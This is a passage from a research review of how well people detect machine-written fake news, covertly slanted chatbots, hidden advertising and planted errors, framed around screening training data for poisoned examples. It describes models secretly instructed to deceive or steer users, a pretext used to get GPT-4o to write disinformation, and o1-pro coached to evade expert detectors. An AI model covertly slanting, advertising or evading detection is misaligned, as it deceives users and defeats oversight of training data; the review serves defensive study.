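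*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025) tested whether people who know a subject are harder to fool, using ten true articles about South Africa and ten altered versions by GPT-4o. The researchers told the model that they needed ideas for a novel and asked it to identify the key figure in each article, invent disinformation about that person and rewrite the text without changing its tone or length. Fifty-six South Africans and 33 people from other countries rated all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

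One of the true articles reported that a provincial police commissioner had accused senior officials of colluding with a crime syndicate. GPT-4o kept the accusation but added unnamed government insiders who suggested the commissioner was pursuing a vendetta after missing out on a national post. A planted example could look much like this, with most of the original facts intact and a few additions that turn the reader against one person.

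Participants rated the altered articles slightly more credible than the true ones (3.37 versus 3.27). Each person saw both versions of every story, which should have made the task easier.

Schlippe and colleagues report that South Africans were better than other participants at recognising true news and worse at recognising fakes. They suggest that greater trust may explain this, and their figures support this explanation. South Africans gave an average rating of 3.45 across all the articles, while the others gave 3.04, so the two groups had different thresholds. Neither group could tell the articles apart, as fakes scored higher than true articles by 0.08 points among South Africans and 0.27 among the rest. The paper doesn't give the spread of ratings needed to calculate d′, but it would be around zero or slightly negative for both groups.

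South Africans cited personal knowledge of the topic at the same rate, 15.5 per cent, for wrong answers as for right ones. The sample was small, and about two-thirds of participants were under 25. Ten pairs of articles from one prompt also cannot represent all false news. Still, familiarity with a country didn't help here, perhaps because the invented claims were about private motives, which even a regular newspaper reader couldn't know.

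How much it helps a reviewer to look things up depends on the quality of what they find. Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection*, studied false claims that pair a real photograph with the wrong caption. They had GPT-4 write passages of at most 64 tokens (about 50 words) related to the captions. Some passages supported the caption, some contradicted it and others only described the people or organisations in it. They used an image model to make accompanying pictures.

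Twenty people judged whether ten of these claims were true, before and after reading the polluted evidence. They recognised 29.83 per cent of the passages and 73.79 per cent of the pictures as machine-generated. After reading the evidence, they reversed 41.84 per cent of their initially correct judgements.

The reversals matter more to a curator than the recognition rate, because they are a more direct sign of harm and the recognition rate is reported without a false-alarm rate. However, Yan and colleagues do not report how many wrong judgements people corrected, or how many people changed their minds after a second look at genuine evidence. If the effect is real, a reviewer who searches online to check a doubtful claim about trams could become less accurate, provided that whoever planted the claim had also published pages to support it.

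### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

People struggled to tell machine-written text from human writing even before ChatGPT. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowdworkers to judge whether each of five texts was written by a human or a machine. The texts were drawn from stories, local news and recipes, and half were human-written. Workers were right 57.9 per cent of the time when the machine-written texts came from GPT-2, and 49.9 per cent when they came from GPT-3, a much larger model.

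The change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is clearest for stories. Workers flagged 56 per cent of GPT-2's stories and about 32 per cent of human ones, a d′ of 0.6. They flagged only 36 per cent of GPT-3's stories and about 41 per cent of human ones, a d′ of −0.1. The figures for human stories are approximate false-alarm rates, calculated from the paper's hit rates and precision (the share of flagged texts that were machine-written).

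The workers' explanations help show why. In a sample of 150, 45 mentioned spelling, grammar or punctuation, which GPT-3 handled well. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same features, with some treating errors as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine.

Clark and colleagues then tried to train 1,170 new workers. One group read advice on what to look for, another practised on three texts and saw the right answer after each, and a third practised on three pairs of human and machine text. Practice on single texts worked best, but it raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent, and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes when each was tested separately. If workers have no bias towards either answer, 55 per cent corresponds to a d′ of 0.25.

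*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises a 2023 experiment by Spitale and colleagues, in which 697 people read true and false tweets, some written by GPT-3 and some by Twitter users. They judged whether the tweets were true and who had written them. They couldn't tell which were GPT-3's, but they were good at recognising false ones, scoring 0.92 for tweets by people and 0.89 for tweets by GPT-3, a small but statistically significant difference. Failing to identify machine writing evidently did little to stop people from noticing false tweets.

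Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, came closer to testing the effect of plausible prose. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rewrite news stories that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had found false. For some versions, they asked it only to paraphrase the story, and for others, to make the story more convincing in a "serious, calm and informative" style while keeping the content the same. Ten crowdworkers labelled each story factual or nonfactual from reading alone.

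The workers caught 40.7 per cent of the originals, 38.4 per cent of the paraphrases and 24.2 per cent of the calm rewrites. Machine wording alone therefore made little difference, but the instruction to sound calm and convincing made false stories much harder to catch. Nine of the ten workers did worse on the rewrites than on the originals. The workers' lowest rate was 9.6 per cent, on news that ChatGPT made up when asked simply to write a piece of news.

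Every story in this experiment was false, so there is no false-alarm rate, and the low figures may partly reflect a reluctance to call anything nonfactual. The differences between them are more reliable, because the same workers judged all the stories in a shuffled order and presumably kept to one threshold. On the bell-curve model behind d′, the effect of the calm rewrite is

z(40.7%) − z(24.2%) ≈ 0.46

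The rewritten stories aroused less suspicion than the originals by nearly half a standard deviation. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 on the originals would have a d′ of only slightly more than 0.5 on the rewrites. The workers judged only 50 rewrites, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the change took a single line of instructions that any supplier with an agenda could have thought of.

### Telling true news from false

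The evidence on whether people can tell true news from false is much larger and more encouraging. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. Among participants with individual data available, 79.92 per cent rated true news higher than false news. If we treat 1.12 as a d′, a typical participant would be right about 71 per cent of the time on an even mix of true and false news. When people erred, they were somewhat more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news.

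This is far better than the performance in South Africa, and the choice of false news probably explains much of the difference. Pfänder and Altay left out nearly all studies in which researchers made up the false items. Most of the remaining false items came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which examine stories after somebody has doubted them. False news that circulates also tends to be more sensational and surprising than true news, and readers can pick up on that. GPT-4o's altered articles kept the tone of the originals, so readers didn't have that clue.

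Three of the 67 papers avoided this problem by collecting headlines as news outlets published them and having participants rate them at about the same time as fact-checkers or the researchers did. The 10,170 US participants in these studies were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than participants in the meta-analysis as a whole, and they erred towards believing false headlines. A reviewer of new training data is in a similar position, because nobody has yet picked out the doubtful items.

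Pfänder and Altay also point out that asking people to rate accuracy may make them pay more attention to it, so the meta-analysis may overstate how well a reviewer with only general instructions would do.

In 14 of the papers, researchers varied whether the news suited the participant's politics. This had no significant effect on how well people told true from false, but people were much more sceptical of news that went against their side, whether true or false (by 0.78 standard deviations). That may help explain why Da San Martino and colleagues found their annotators unlikely to label propaganda they agreed with. Such annotators may notice as much as anyone else but need more convincing before they flag it. A planted example gets through whether reviewers miss it or notice it without flagging it, but in the second case reviewers with different politics could compensate for one another.

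Formal education seems to matter less than a developer might hope. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes a meta-analysis of 31 US experiments, which found that older adults, Democrats and people who think more analytically were better at telling true news from false. Education made no significant difference. Hiring reviewers with degrees may have other benefits, but a developer would still need to test them.

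### People who know how models write

The most pessimistic findings about whether people can tell machine-written text from human writing come from people with little relevant practice. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, first tested five freelancers. Four of them never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who all did well too.

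Each batch contained 30 articles from US publications and 30 that a model had written for the same titles and subtitles. In the first batch, which used GPT-4o, the five frequent users flagged 92.7 per cent of the machine-written articles on average, with a false-alarm rate of 3 to 4 per cent. This gives a d′ of more than 3, which is exceptional for any judgement in this field. The inexperienced group had a d′ of about 0.1 but rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.39.

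| Who judged what | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: crowdworkers, source, GPT-2 stories | 56% | about 32% | 0.6 |
| Clark and colleagues: crowdworkers, source, GPT-3 stories | 36% | about 41% | −0.1 |
| Russell and colleagues: inexperienced readers, source, GPT-4o articles | 56.7% | about 52% | 0.1 |
| Russell and colleagues: frequent users, source, GPT-4o articles | 92.7% | 3–4% | 3.2–3.3 |
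| Loth and colleagues: website visitors, truth, machine-written news | 75.1% | 34.2% | 1.1 |
| Chen and Shu: crowdworkers, truth, calm rewrites of false stories | 24.2% | no true stories | unknown |

The frequent users had learned to look for overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", lists of exactly three things, and quotations in which every speaker sounded alike. One of them also watched for names, and 63.3 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did include an Emily or a Sarah. Inexperienced readers often went wrong by treating any unusual word or a neutral tone as a sign of machine writing.

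This is compatible with the poor results that Clark and colleagues reported. Their workers had at most a few practice texts and read passages cut off soon after 100 words. Russell's group had long experience of writing with models and read whole articles, which offer more clues. Imitating three human-written samples may also have made GPT-3's text harder to recognise, since it left less room for the house style that gives later chatbots away.

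Russell and colleagues then tried to fool their experts. Paraphrasing GPT-4o's articles barely affected the results. They next used o1-pro, a newer reasoning model, and finally gave it a guide to the clues the experts used and told it to avoid them. A majority vote of the five experts was wrong on only one of the study's 300 articles.

One of the five experts, however, had caught between 86.7 and 100 per cent of machine-written articles in the earlier batches, but caught only 16.7 per cent of o1-pro's and none when o1-pro had the guide. The expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. The majority vote hid this failure, and averaging the five experts' results would have hidden how severe it was. Models have changed a lot since o1-pro, so even a skilled group would need regular testing on new ones.

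The five freelancers' results show that some people can recognise machine-written text, but five is too few to show that most frequent users can. The results also show that the skill consists of knowing how models write, which a clinician or peer reviewer with deep knowledge of a subject might not know.

### Outside the answer key

Suppose a developer hires these experts to screen 10,000 training examples. A model wrote half of the ordinary examples at the developer's request, and another 100 examples are planted, all of them machine-written. At their average rates, the experts would flag about 4,900 examples, including 93 of the planted ones. Removing everything they flagged would eliminate most of the planted examples, but it would also discard nearly half of the collection. If the supplier had written the planted examples by hand, the experts would flag only about four of them. In both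 cases the experts would have done their job well, because it was to identify machine-written text.

Experiments on truth have a different limit, because their scoring has no category for a true text with a slant. In the South African article, GPT-4o invented insiders with a story about a vendetta, but it also changed the tone. The original said that the police commissioner had "dropped a bombshell", and the altered version said that he had made "controversial claims that raised eyebrows". Schlippe and colleagues list this change among the disinformation because it makes his accusations seem less credible, yet it contains no clear falsehood. If GPT-4o had made only this change, the article would still have counted as true, and a participant who noticed the slant and rated it as fake would have been marked wrong.

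## Experiments on slanted text that readers were not told to look for

Reviewers of training data are seldom told to look for slant. In the experiments closest to their situation, people saw slanted text while doing something else, such as writing a post or planning a budget, and were asked afterwards whether they had noticed. Participants therefore had to judge from memory whether the text was slanted or, in the advertising studies, whether it had an agenda.

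### Writing with a one-sided assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. About 500 wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions by pressing the tab key. The researchers had secretly instructed the model behind the assistant, GPT-3, to argue in favour of social media for half of this group and against it for the other half.

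The suggestions were clearly slanted. In a sample, raters judged that 86 per cent of the full sentences supported the intended view and 8 per cent were balanced. When the assistant only finished a sentence that the participant had begun, 62 per cent of its suggestions supported the intended view.

Afterwards, participants said whether they agreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Among participants whose opinion the assistant supported, 10 per cent disagreed. Among those whose opinion it contradicted, 30 per cent disagreed and more than half agreed.

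These figures probably understate how many people noticed the slant, because the question combined reasonableness with balance, and someone could find an argument reasonable while seeing that it was one-sided. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, since nobody used a balanced assistant.

The raters, like the participants, came from Prolific and had no special training. When two of them judged which side a sentence took, they agreed 84.1 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. This kappa is far higher than most of those in the annotation studies, where people had to decide whether a text was biased. Ordinary people can evidently tell which side a sentence supports. But a sentence in favour of social media amounts to slant only as part of a long run of them, and most participants seem not to have added the sentences up. A developer might get better results by asking reviewers which side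 each answer helps and totalling their judgements in a spreadsheet than by asking them whether the answers are balanced.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two similar experiments, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, and GPT-3.5 made suggestions in favour of them. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Most people who used the biased assistant were unaware of its bias, and most denied that it had influenced them. The earlier result was therefore not limited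 to GPT-3 or to social media, although four of the six researchers had also worked on the earlier experiment.

One group in the first experiment read the model's arguments as a plain list before writing. This is closer to a reviewer's work, because reviewers read finished text rather than write with it. The list changed people's opinions less than the autocomplete, which moved them by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. This doesn't show that people who read the list were better at noticing the slant, because a one-sided list can fail to persuade people who never noticed that it was one-sided.

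Static text can influence people. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), researchers placed slanted summaries among search results on four debated topics. Readers' attitudes and policy preferences ended up closer to the summary's position than those of people who saw no summary. Readers also found the summaries more useful when they emphasised health harms than when they emphasised benefits. This is a problem for developers who collect helpfulness ratings, because those ratings can depend on which way a text leans.

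### How many people suspect a neutral chatbot?

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) included the comparison that the co-writing experiment lacked. The researchers assigned each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They also played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, welfare and services for veterans, and asked the chatbot for advice.

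The researchers gave the biased versions hidden instructions to respond as a "radical right US Republican" or a "radical left US Democrat", but to avoid revealing words such as "conservative" or "liberal". They had tested several instructions and chosen ones that produced a strong bias without making it too obvious. In the budget task, the conservative chatbot talked about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one talked about equity and vulnerable residents. Both differed from the neutral chatbot in which aspects of the decision they emphasised, but not significantly in their use of persuasion techniques such as repetition or appeals to authority. A reviewer using a checklist of propaganda techniques would therefore have had little evidence of the bias.

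At the end, participants said whether the models they had used were "biased in any way". Of the 188 people with a biased chatbot, 101 said yes, or 54 per cent. The paper does not state how many people called the neutral chatbot biased, but its appendix gives enough information to work this out. Across all three groups, 195 participants answered correctly. Subtracting the 101 who recognised a biased chatbot leaves 94 of the 111 people with the neutral one. The other 17, or 15 per cent, raised a false alarm. That gives

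d′ = z(54%) − z(15%) ≈ 1.1

with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.5. These participants could tell a biased chatbot from a neutral one, though not very well.

The participants had advantages a reviewer lacks. Each had to exchange at least nine messages with a chatbot that always leaned the same way, and could question it about anything that seemed odd. The final question also mentioned bias, which could have prompted some people to recognise it in retrospect. Anyone who answered yes counted as correct, even if they had the direction wrong or were thinking of another kind of bias.

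A reviewer often sees only one reply. If participants had combined the evidence from nine independent replies perfectly, their sensitivity to a single reply would have been 1.1/√9, or about 0.4. People don't combine evidence perfectly, so the real figure is probably higher, but it should still be well below 1.1.

### Seeing the product but not the advertisement

Covert advertising is a good test of whether people can infer an agenda, because advertisers always have one. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers built a chatbot that worked products into its answers. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. In the groups with advertising, the chatbot promoted a product whenever it was even remotely relevant, an average of 7.87 times per conversation.

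Between 67 and 88 per cent of participants in these groups noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One thought the chatbot was "just giving suggestions". Another, who had asked for a story, noticed that Marvel appeared in it but considered this relevant. Asking these two participants to look more closely would not have helped, because they had already seen the planted material and found an innocent explanation for it. Such explanations are easy to find because an ordinary chatbot also mentions brands.

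Some groups saw a small blue "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained an advertisement. About half of those asked about the link said they hadn't noticed it, and almost nobody clicked on it.

A few participants with more chatbot experience recognised the advertising immediately. One called it "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that". Like the frequent ChatGPT users Russell and colleagues tested, they relied on knowing how chatbots normally write. A reviewer who knew how often ordinary answers about note-taking recommend a particular app would be better able to question a supplier whose answers always recommended it.

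Quality ratings did not reliably expose the advertising either. Participants generally saw the chatbot with advertisements as more biased and less trustworthy. But the group whose chatbot used GPT-4o and carried unlabelled advertisements gave the highest ratings of the six groups for helpfulness, credibility and relevance. Each group had only about 30 people, so that ranking may be due to chance, but the ratings do show that covert advertising need not make an answer seem unhelpful.

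*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reports a higher rate of detection. Participants chose between two products after talking to a chatbot that steered them towards one, and 61 per cent noticed the attempt. A recommendation for one of only two products is easier to see as an attempt to steer than a brand name in a story.

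### Noticing is different from resisting

Many of these experiments were designed mainly to measure whether slanted text persuades readers. In screening training data, all that matters is whether reviewers flag the text, and they can flag an answer that persuaded them or pass one that didn't. The most striking results are therefore weaker evidence about detection than they seem.

The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues shows that people can be more aware of an assistant's influence while being less aware of its slant. Participants whose views matched the assistant's were less likely to call it unbalanced than those it contradicted, but more likely to say it had inspired or changed their argument (34 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent).

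Noticing the slant also doesn't seem to protect people much from being swayed by it. In the shopping experiment, the chatbot was as effective at steering people who noticed the attempt as people who didn't. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that attitudes changed even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

Fisher and colleagues also conclude that participants who recognised the bias were influenced as much as those who did not, but their analysis gives little support for this. They measured changes of opinion on a scale from liberal to conservative, and added a single term for recognising bias. If people who recognised the bias did resist it, those with a conservative chatbot would have moved less to the right, and those with a liberal one less to the left. These effects would largely cancel out in a single term covering both groups. The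 researchers also acknowledge as weaknesses that the sample was small for this question and that they measured recognition only after the conversations. The finding that people with more knowledge of AI were slightly less influenced has the same cancellation problem.

Persuasion could still affect a reviewer's work over time. If hundreds of slanted answers turned a reviewer against trams, later answers with the same slant would match the reviewer's own opinion, and the co-writing results suggest this would make the slant harder to notice. Whether this happens is unknown, since the experiments measured opinions soon after exposure.

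### Why one warning worked and others failed

The easiest remedy would be to warn reviewers that some of the text may be slanted. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings in their second experiment, telling some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the change in participants' attitudes.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had more success. Their 2,144 US participants each held what most academic economists would consider a misconception, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to change the participant's mind without deception. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

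| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 |
| General warning that AI may be biased | about the same as no warning |
| Warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party | 0.93 |
| Similar warning, plus the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive and a photograph | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. Most of the persuasion therefore survived, but people wrote more in reply and argued more.

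The most useful clue to why other warnings fail is the general warning, which told people that AI systems might be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. An earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, reports an effect of 0.017 standard deviations (standard error 0.058) for this warning, so it was almost certainly weaker than the strongest warning, whose effect was 0.223. People resisted when the warning told them that the chatbot leaned against their own side. A developer who could give reviewers such a specific warning would already know much of what the reviewers were supposed to discover.

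The experiments differ in other ways that may explain the results. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants argued with an open opponent about something they already believed, and could reply three times. Williams-Ceci's participants were writing their own essays while suggestions appeared in them, so resisting meant disagreeing with text that might become their own. An experiment with 1,097 people divided among several groups could also easily miss a 28 per cent cut in a half-point shift, which would be only 0.14 points.

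DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning did not help people tell slanted text from fair text. The chatbot was told to defend the economists' consensus truthfully in every group, so the warning made people more resistant to a correction that was probably right. Among people who had strongly believed a misconception, 34.4 per cent abandoned it without a warning, compared with 22.1 per cent after the strongest warning. The warning seems more likely to have lowered people's threshold for suspicion than to have raised their d′ (their ability to tell the two kinds of text apart), so a similar warning about a supplier might also make reviewers flag more of its ordinary examples.

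Warnings can improve judgement when people have a way to check what they are told. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes three experiments in which participants classified items with the help of a biased AI system. In the first, researchers told some participants how often the system was wrong, and in the second they gave some a general warning. Both warnings reduced errors. In the third, participants given a general warning still followed the system's mistakes while using it, but were less likely to repeat them when they later worked alone. Each item had a correct classification, so a suspicious participant could look again and find the error, whereas a reviewer who looks again at the slanted tram answer will find that every sentence is true.

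### Why agreement hides a slant

The gap between 10 and 30 per cent in the co-writing experiment is large. On the bell-curve model,

z(30%) − z(10%) ≈ 0.76

so it is as if the slant aroused three-quarters of a standard deviation less suspicion when it suited the reader. For comparison, Chen and Shu's calm, convincing rewrites of false stories reduced suspicion by about 0.46. The co-writing experiment can't show whether readers who agreed with the assistant really saw less of the slant or, as Pfänder and Altay's evidence on news suggests, needed more convincing before they complained.

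The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers asked participants only after the task what they had believed before it, to avoid making them commit to an opinion in advance. The assistant slightly affected those answers too. Some people it had persuaded probably mistakenly recalled agreeing all along, and they may also have been the least likely to notice the slant, which would make the gap look bigger than it was.

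Agreeing with a text probably still makes readers less likely to notice its slant. Readers who disagree are more likely to stop and ask why a sentence is there, and to know what the text has left out. A tram enthusiast reading the slanted answer would probably notice that it left out capacity and running costs, because those are the enthusiast's best arguments. A sceptic might think the answer had covered everything important. Readers may also judge balance by how far a text is from their own position, so one that shares it seems balanced.

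This has serious consequences for a developer whose reviewers think alike. Suppose that five people independently review each planted example, and that each flags 10 per cent of those they agree with and 30 per cent of those they disagree with. The co-writing rates come from people who saw many suggestions while writing, so the numbers are only illustrative:

| Views of the five reviewers | At least one flags the example | A majority flags it |
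|---|---|---|
| All agree with the slant | 41% | 0.9% |
| Three agree, two disagree | 64% | 3.7% |
| All disagree | 83% | 16% |

A majority vote would be nearly useless in a group that agreed with the slant. Acting on any single flag works much better, and replacing two of the five reviewers with people who disagree with the slant raises the share of slanted examples caught from 41 to 64 per cent. However, acting on single flags also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary examples, at least one of the five would flag 23 per cent of them. The table also overstates how much reviewers would catch, because real reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as they did in the Wikipedia experiment by Recasens and colleagues.

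A group of like-minded reviewers can also introduce its own slant, even when every reviewer acts in good faith. Suppose a collection has 100 planted examples on each side of an issue, and five reviewers all favour the same side. If the developer removes everything that at least one of them flags, about 59 examples remain on the reviewers' side and 17 on the other, a lean of more than three to one.

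Recruiting from a general crowdwork platform does not guarantee a mixture of views. Six in ten of the participants Jakesch and colleagues recruited through Prolific leaned liberal. Fisher and colleagues used the same platform but recruited equal numbers from each party, and a developer could do the same. But party affiliation is a poor predictor of people's views on trams, and a worse one of their views on a brand of software. On such subjects, a developer would have to ask reviewers for their opinions before they read the supplier's text.

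## Experts reading text in their own field

A developer whose crowdworkers miss slanted text could hire specialists instead, such as physicians to read medical answers. Most of the evidence on whether this would help comes from medicine, where journals have tested their own reviewers by deliberately adding flaws to papers, and researchers have shown doctors reports of the same trial with and without a slant. In these studies, peer reviewers judged whether a paper was sound, doctors judged whether a treatment worked or a conclusion was valid, and a few biomedical researchers judged whether a machine had written an abstract.

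### Errors planted in research papers

Before a journal publishes a paper, it asks other researchers in the field to look for faults. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn tested this process at the BMJ, a general medical journal. They added eight errors to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process* (2024).

The BMJ then ran a larger test, in which 607 reviewers received three papers over several months (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*). Each paper reported a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, and contained nine major and five minor errors that the researchers had inserted. Some reviewers dropped out, and *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 read each paper.

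Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29 per cent. The averages for the other two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance influenced who got which treatment. This error undermines the whole trial, yet fewer than 40 per cent of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had noticed it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

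Training made little difference. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, gave one group of reviewers a full day of teaching and mailed another a package to work through at home. On the next paper, reviewers in both trained groups found about three major errors on average, and untrained reviewers found 2.13. Six months later the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each group's initial performance.

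However, the trained reviewers became more willing to reject papers. On the second paper, 92 per cent of the home-study group recommended rejection, compared with 76 per cent of the untrained group. On the third, the figures were 91 and 74 per cent. The effect on rejections lasted better than the effect on finding errors, as you would expect if training had partly just made people more suspicious. The experiment can't settle this because every paper was bad, which left no way to measure how often reviewers would reject a sound one.

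Scoring reviewers by the number of errors they reported may also understate how well they did. One reviewer in the BMJ's eight-error test later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had told the editors the paper had fatal flaws, listed three and offered more if asked. That reviewer would have scored three out of eight despite making the right decision. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge the same problem.

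The decision to reject a paper is closer to what a curator of training data needs, and the experts did better at it. Of the reviewers who went on to read at least two of the papers, 70 per cent recommended rejecting the first one, compared with 58 per cent of those who dropped out after the first. At least three in ten reviewers would therefore have let through a paper with nine major errors. Those errors also gave them nine chances to become suspicious, whereas a planted answer in a training collection may contain only one false claim, or none.

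### Good news and famous names

Reviewers are less critical of papers with positive results. In an experiment at two orthopaedic journals, 210 reviewers read one of two versions of an invented paper containing deliberate errors. One version reported a positive result and the other reported no difference between the treatments. Reviewers of the positive version found an average of 0.41 errors, compared with 0.85 for reviewers of the other version. They also gave the methods a higher score, although the methods sections were identical.

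This resembles the co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people were less likely to notice a slant that suited them. A positive result is not quite the same as an agreeable opinion, but in both cases readers seem to have checked less carefully when they liked the conclusion. The orthopaedic reviewers seem to have done so even though they were specialists whose task was to find faults.

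A famous name has a different effect, apparently making reviewers more willing to forgive the faults they notice. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) describes an experiment in which 119 reviewers at a single orthopaedic journal read a paper with five subtle errors. When they could see that its authors were prestigious, 87 per cent recommended acceptance, compared with 68 per cent when the names were hidden. The two groups did not differ in the number of errors they found. A developer could avoid this problem by hiding the supplier's name from reviewers, but that wouldn't help if they welcomed the text's message.

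### Numbers that cannot both be true

An expert might miss a flaw in a trial's design because recognising one takes judgement. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) tested whether readers notice more clear-cut errors. It used a published report on stem cells for heart failure that contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not both be true. For example, a measure of oxygen use fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but the table gave the change as −29.3. Another table listed 18.1 per cent of 200 patients as having a certain condition, which would be 36.2 people.

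The researchers asked 260 readers, ranging from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. Those who reported how long they took spent a median of 20 minutes. Between them, the readers missed 95.3 per cent of the discrepancies; 62 per cent of readers found none, and 82 per cent missed even the most noticeable one. Nobody spotted that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

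Half of the readers were medical students, but excluding them doesn't change the result much. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5 per cent of the discrepancies. Time spent and publishing experience were both weakly correlated with finding more discrepancies (0.22 and 0.13).

The reason may be that many readers didn't do what the researchers had asked. When questioned afterwards, only 30 per cent described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's main tables. Many had compared the two groups of patients or looked for possible conclusions, as doctors normally do when they read a trial. Professional habits can evidently override an instruction, so a developer who adds a line about slant to a physician's guidelines can't count on the physician to read differently.

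One reader did find 26 of the 39. If some people are that much better than their colleagues, testing reviewers on spoiled texts may be more useful than selecting them by their qualifications.

### Spin

The errors above were mostly faults of method or arithmetic. Spin, which in medicine means reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, is closer to what a supplier with an agenda would write. In 2014, Boutron and colleagues tested its effect on clinicians who wrote about trials, ran them or reviewed grant applications. There were 300 of them, mainly from Europe, the United States and Canada, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

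The researchers selected 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which the new treatment had shown no significant benefit on any main outcome but the wording suggested otherwise. They rewrote each abstract without this spin and replaced the treatment names with "treatment A" and "comparator B". Each clinician read a single abstract, and half got one with spin.

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) print one of the pairs in *Caught in the Web of Words*. Both abstracts describe a trial with 400 breast cancer patients. The main outcome was the time until the disease got worse, and the difference between the treatments was well within what chance could produce (P = 0.43). The original abstract called treatment A "as effective as" the comparison treatment and concluded that it was "at least as effective", with results slightly in its favour. The rewritten abstract concluded that treatment A "was not more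 effective".

The original wording goes too far, because a trial that fails to find a difference has not shown that two treatments are equal. Only a reader with some statistical training would object to it. The original abstract also left out two results that the rewritten version included, one of which was the share of patients who had died (35.4 per cent with treatment A and 33.5 per cent with the comparator). Anyone who read only the original therefore could not see part of the slant.

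*'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (2017) reports that clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial than those who read one without it, by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). So spin changed their conclusions, but nobody asked them whether the abstract was slanted.

One hint that the clinicians noticed something is that they rated the trials in the spun abstracts as less rigorous, by 0.59 points. With 150 people in each group and a P value of 0.034, that is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we treat this as a d′, a clinician who flagged the abstracts that seemed least rigorous would be right about 55 per cent of the time on an even mix of spun and unspun abstracts. So they may have been slightly suspicious of the trial while believing more in the treatment.

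Specialists may still be harder to sway than the public. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin*, patients and caregivers who read a news story about an early trial in patients rated the treatment's likely benefit 7.6 out of 10 when the story had spin and 5.8 when it didn't. The 1.8-point gap is more than twice the clinicians' 0.71, but the clinicians read abstracts, which leave less room for exaggeration than news stories do.

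### Doctors who were asked about the conclusion

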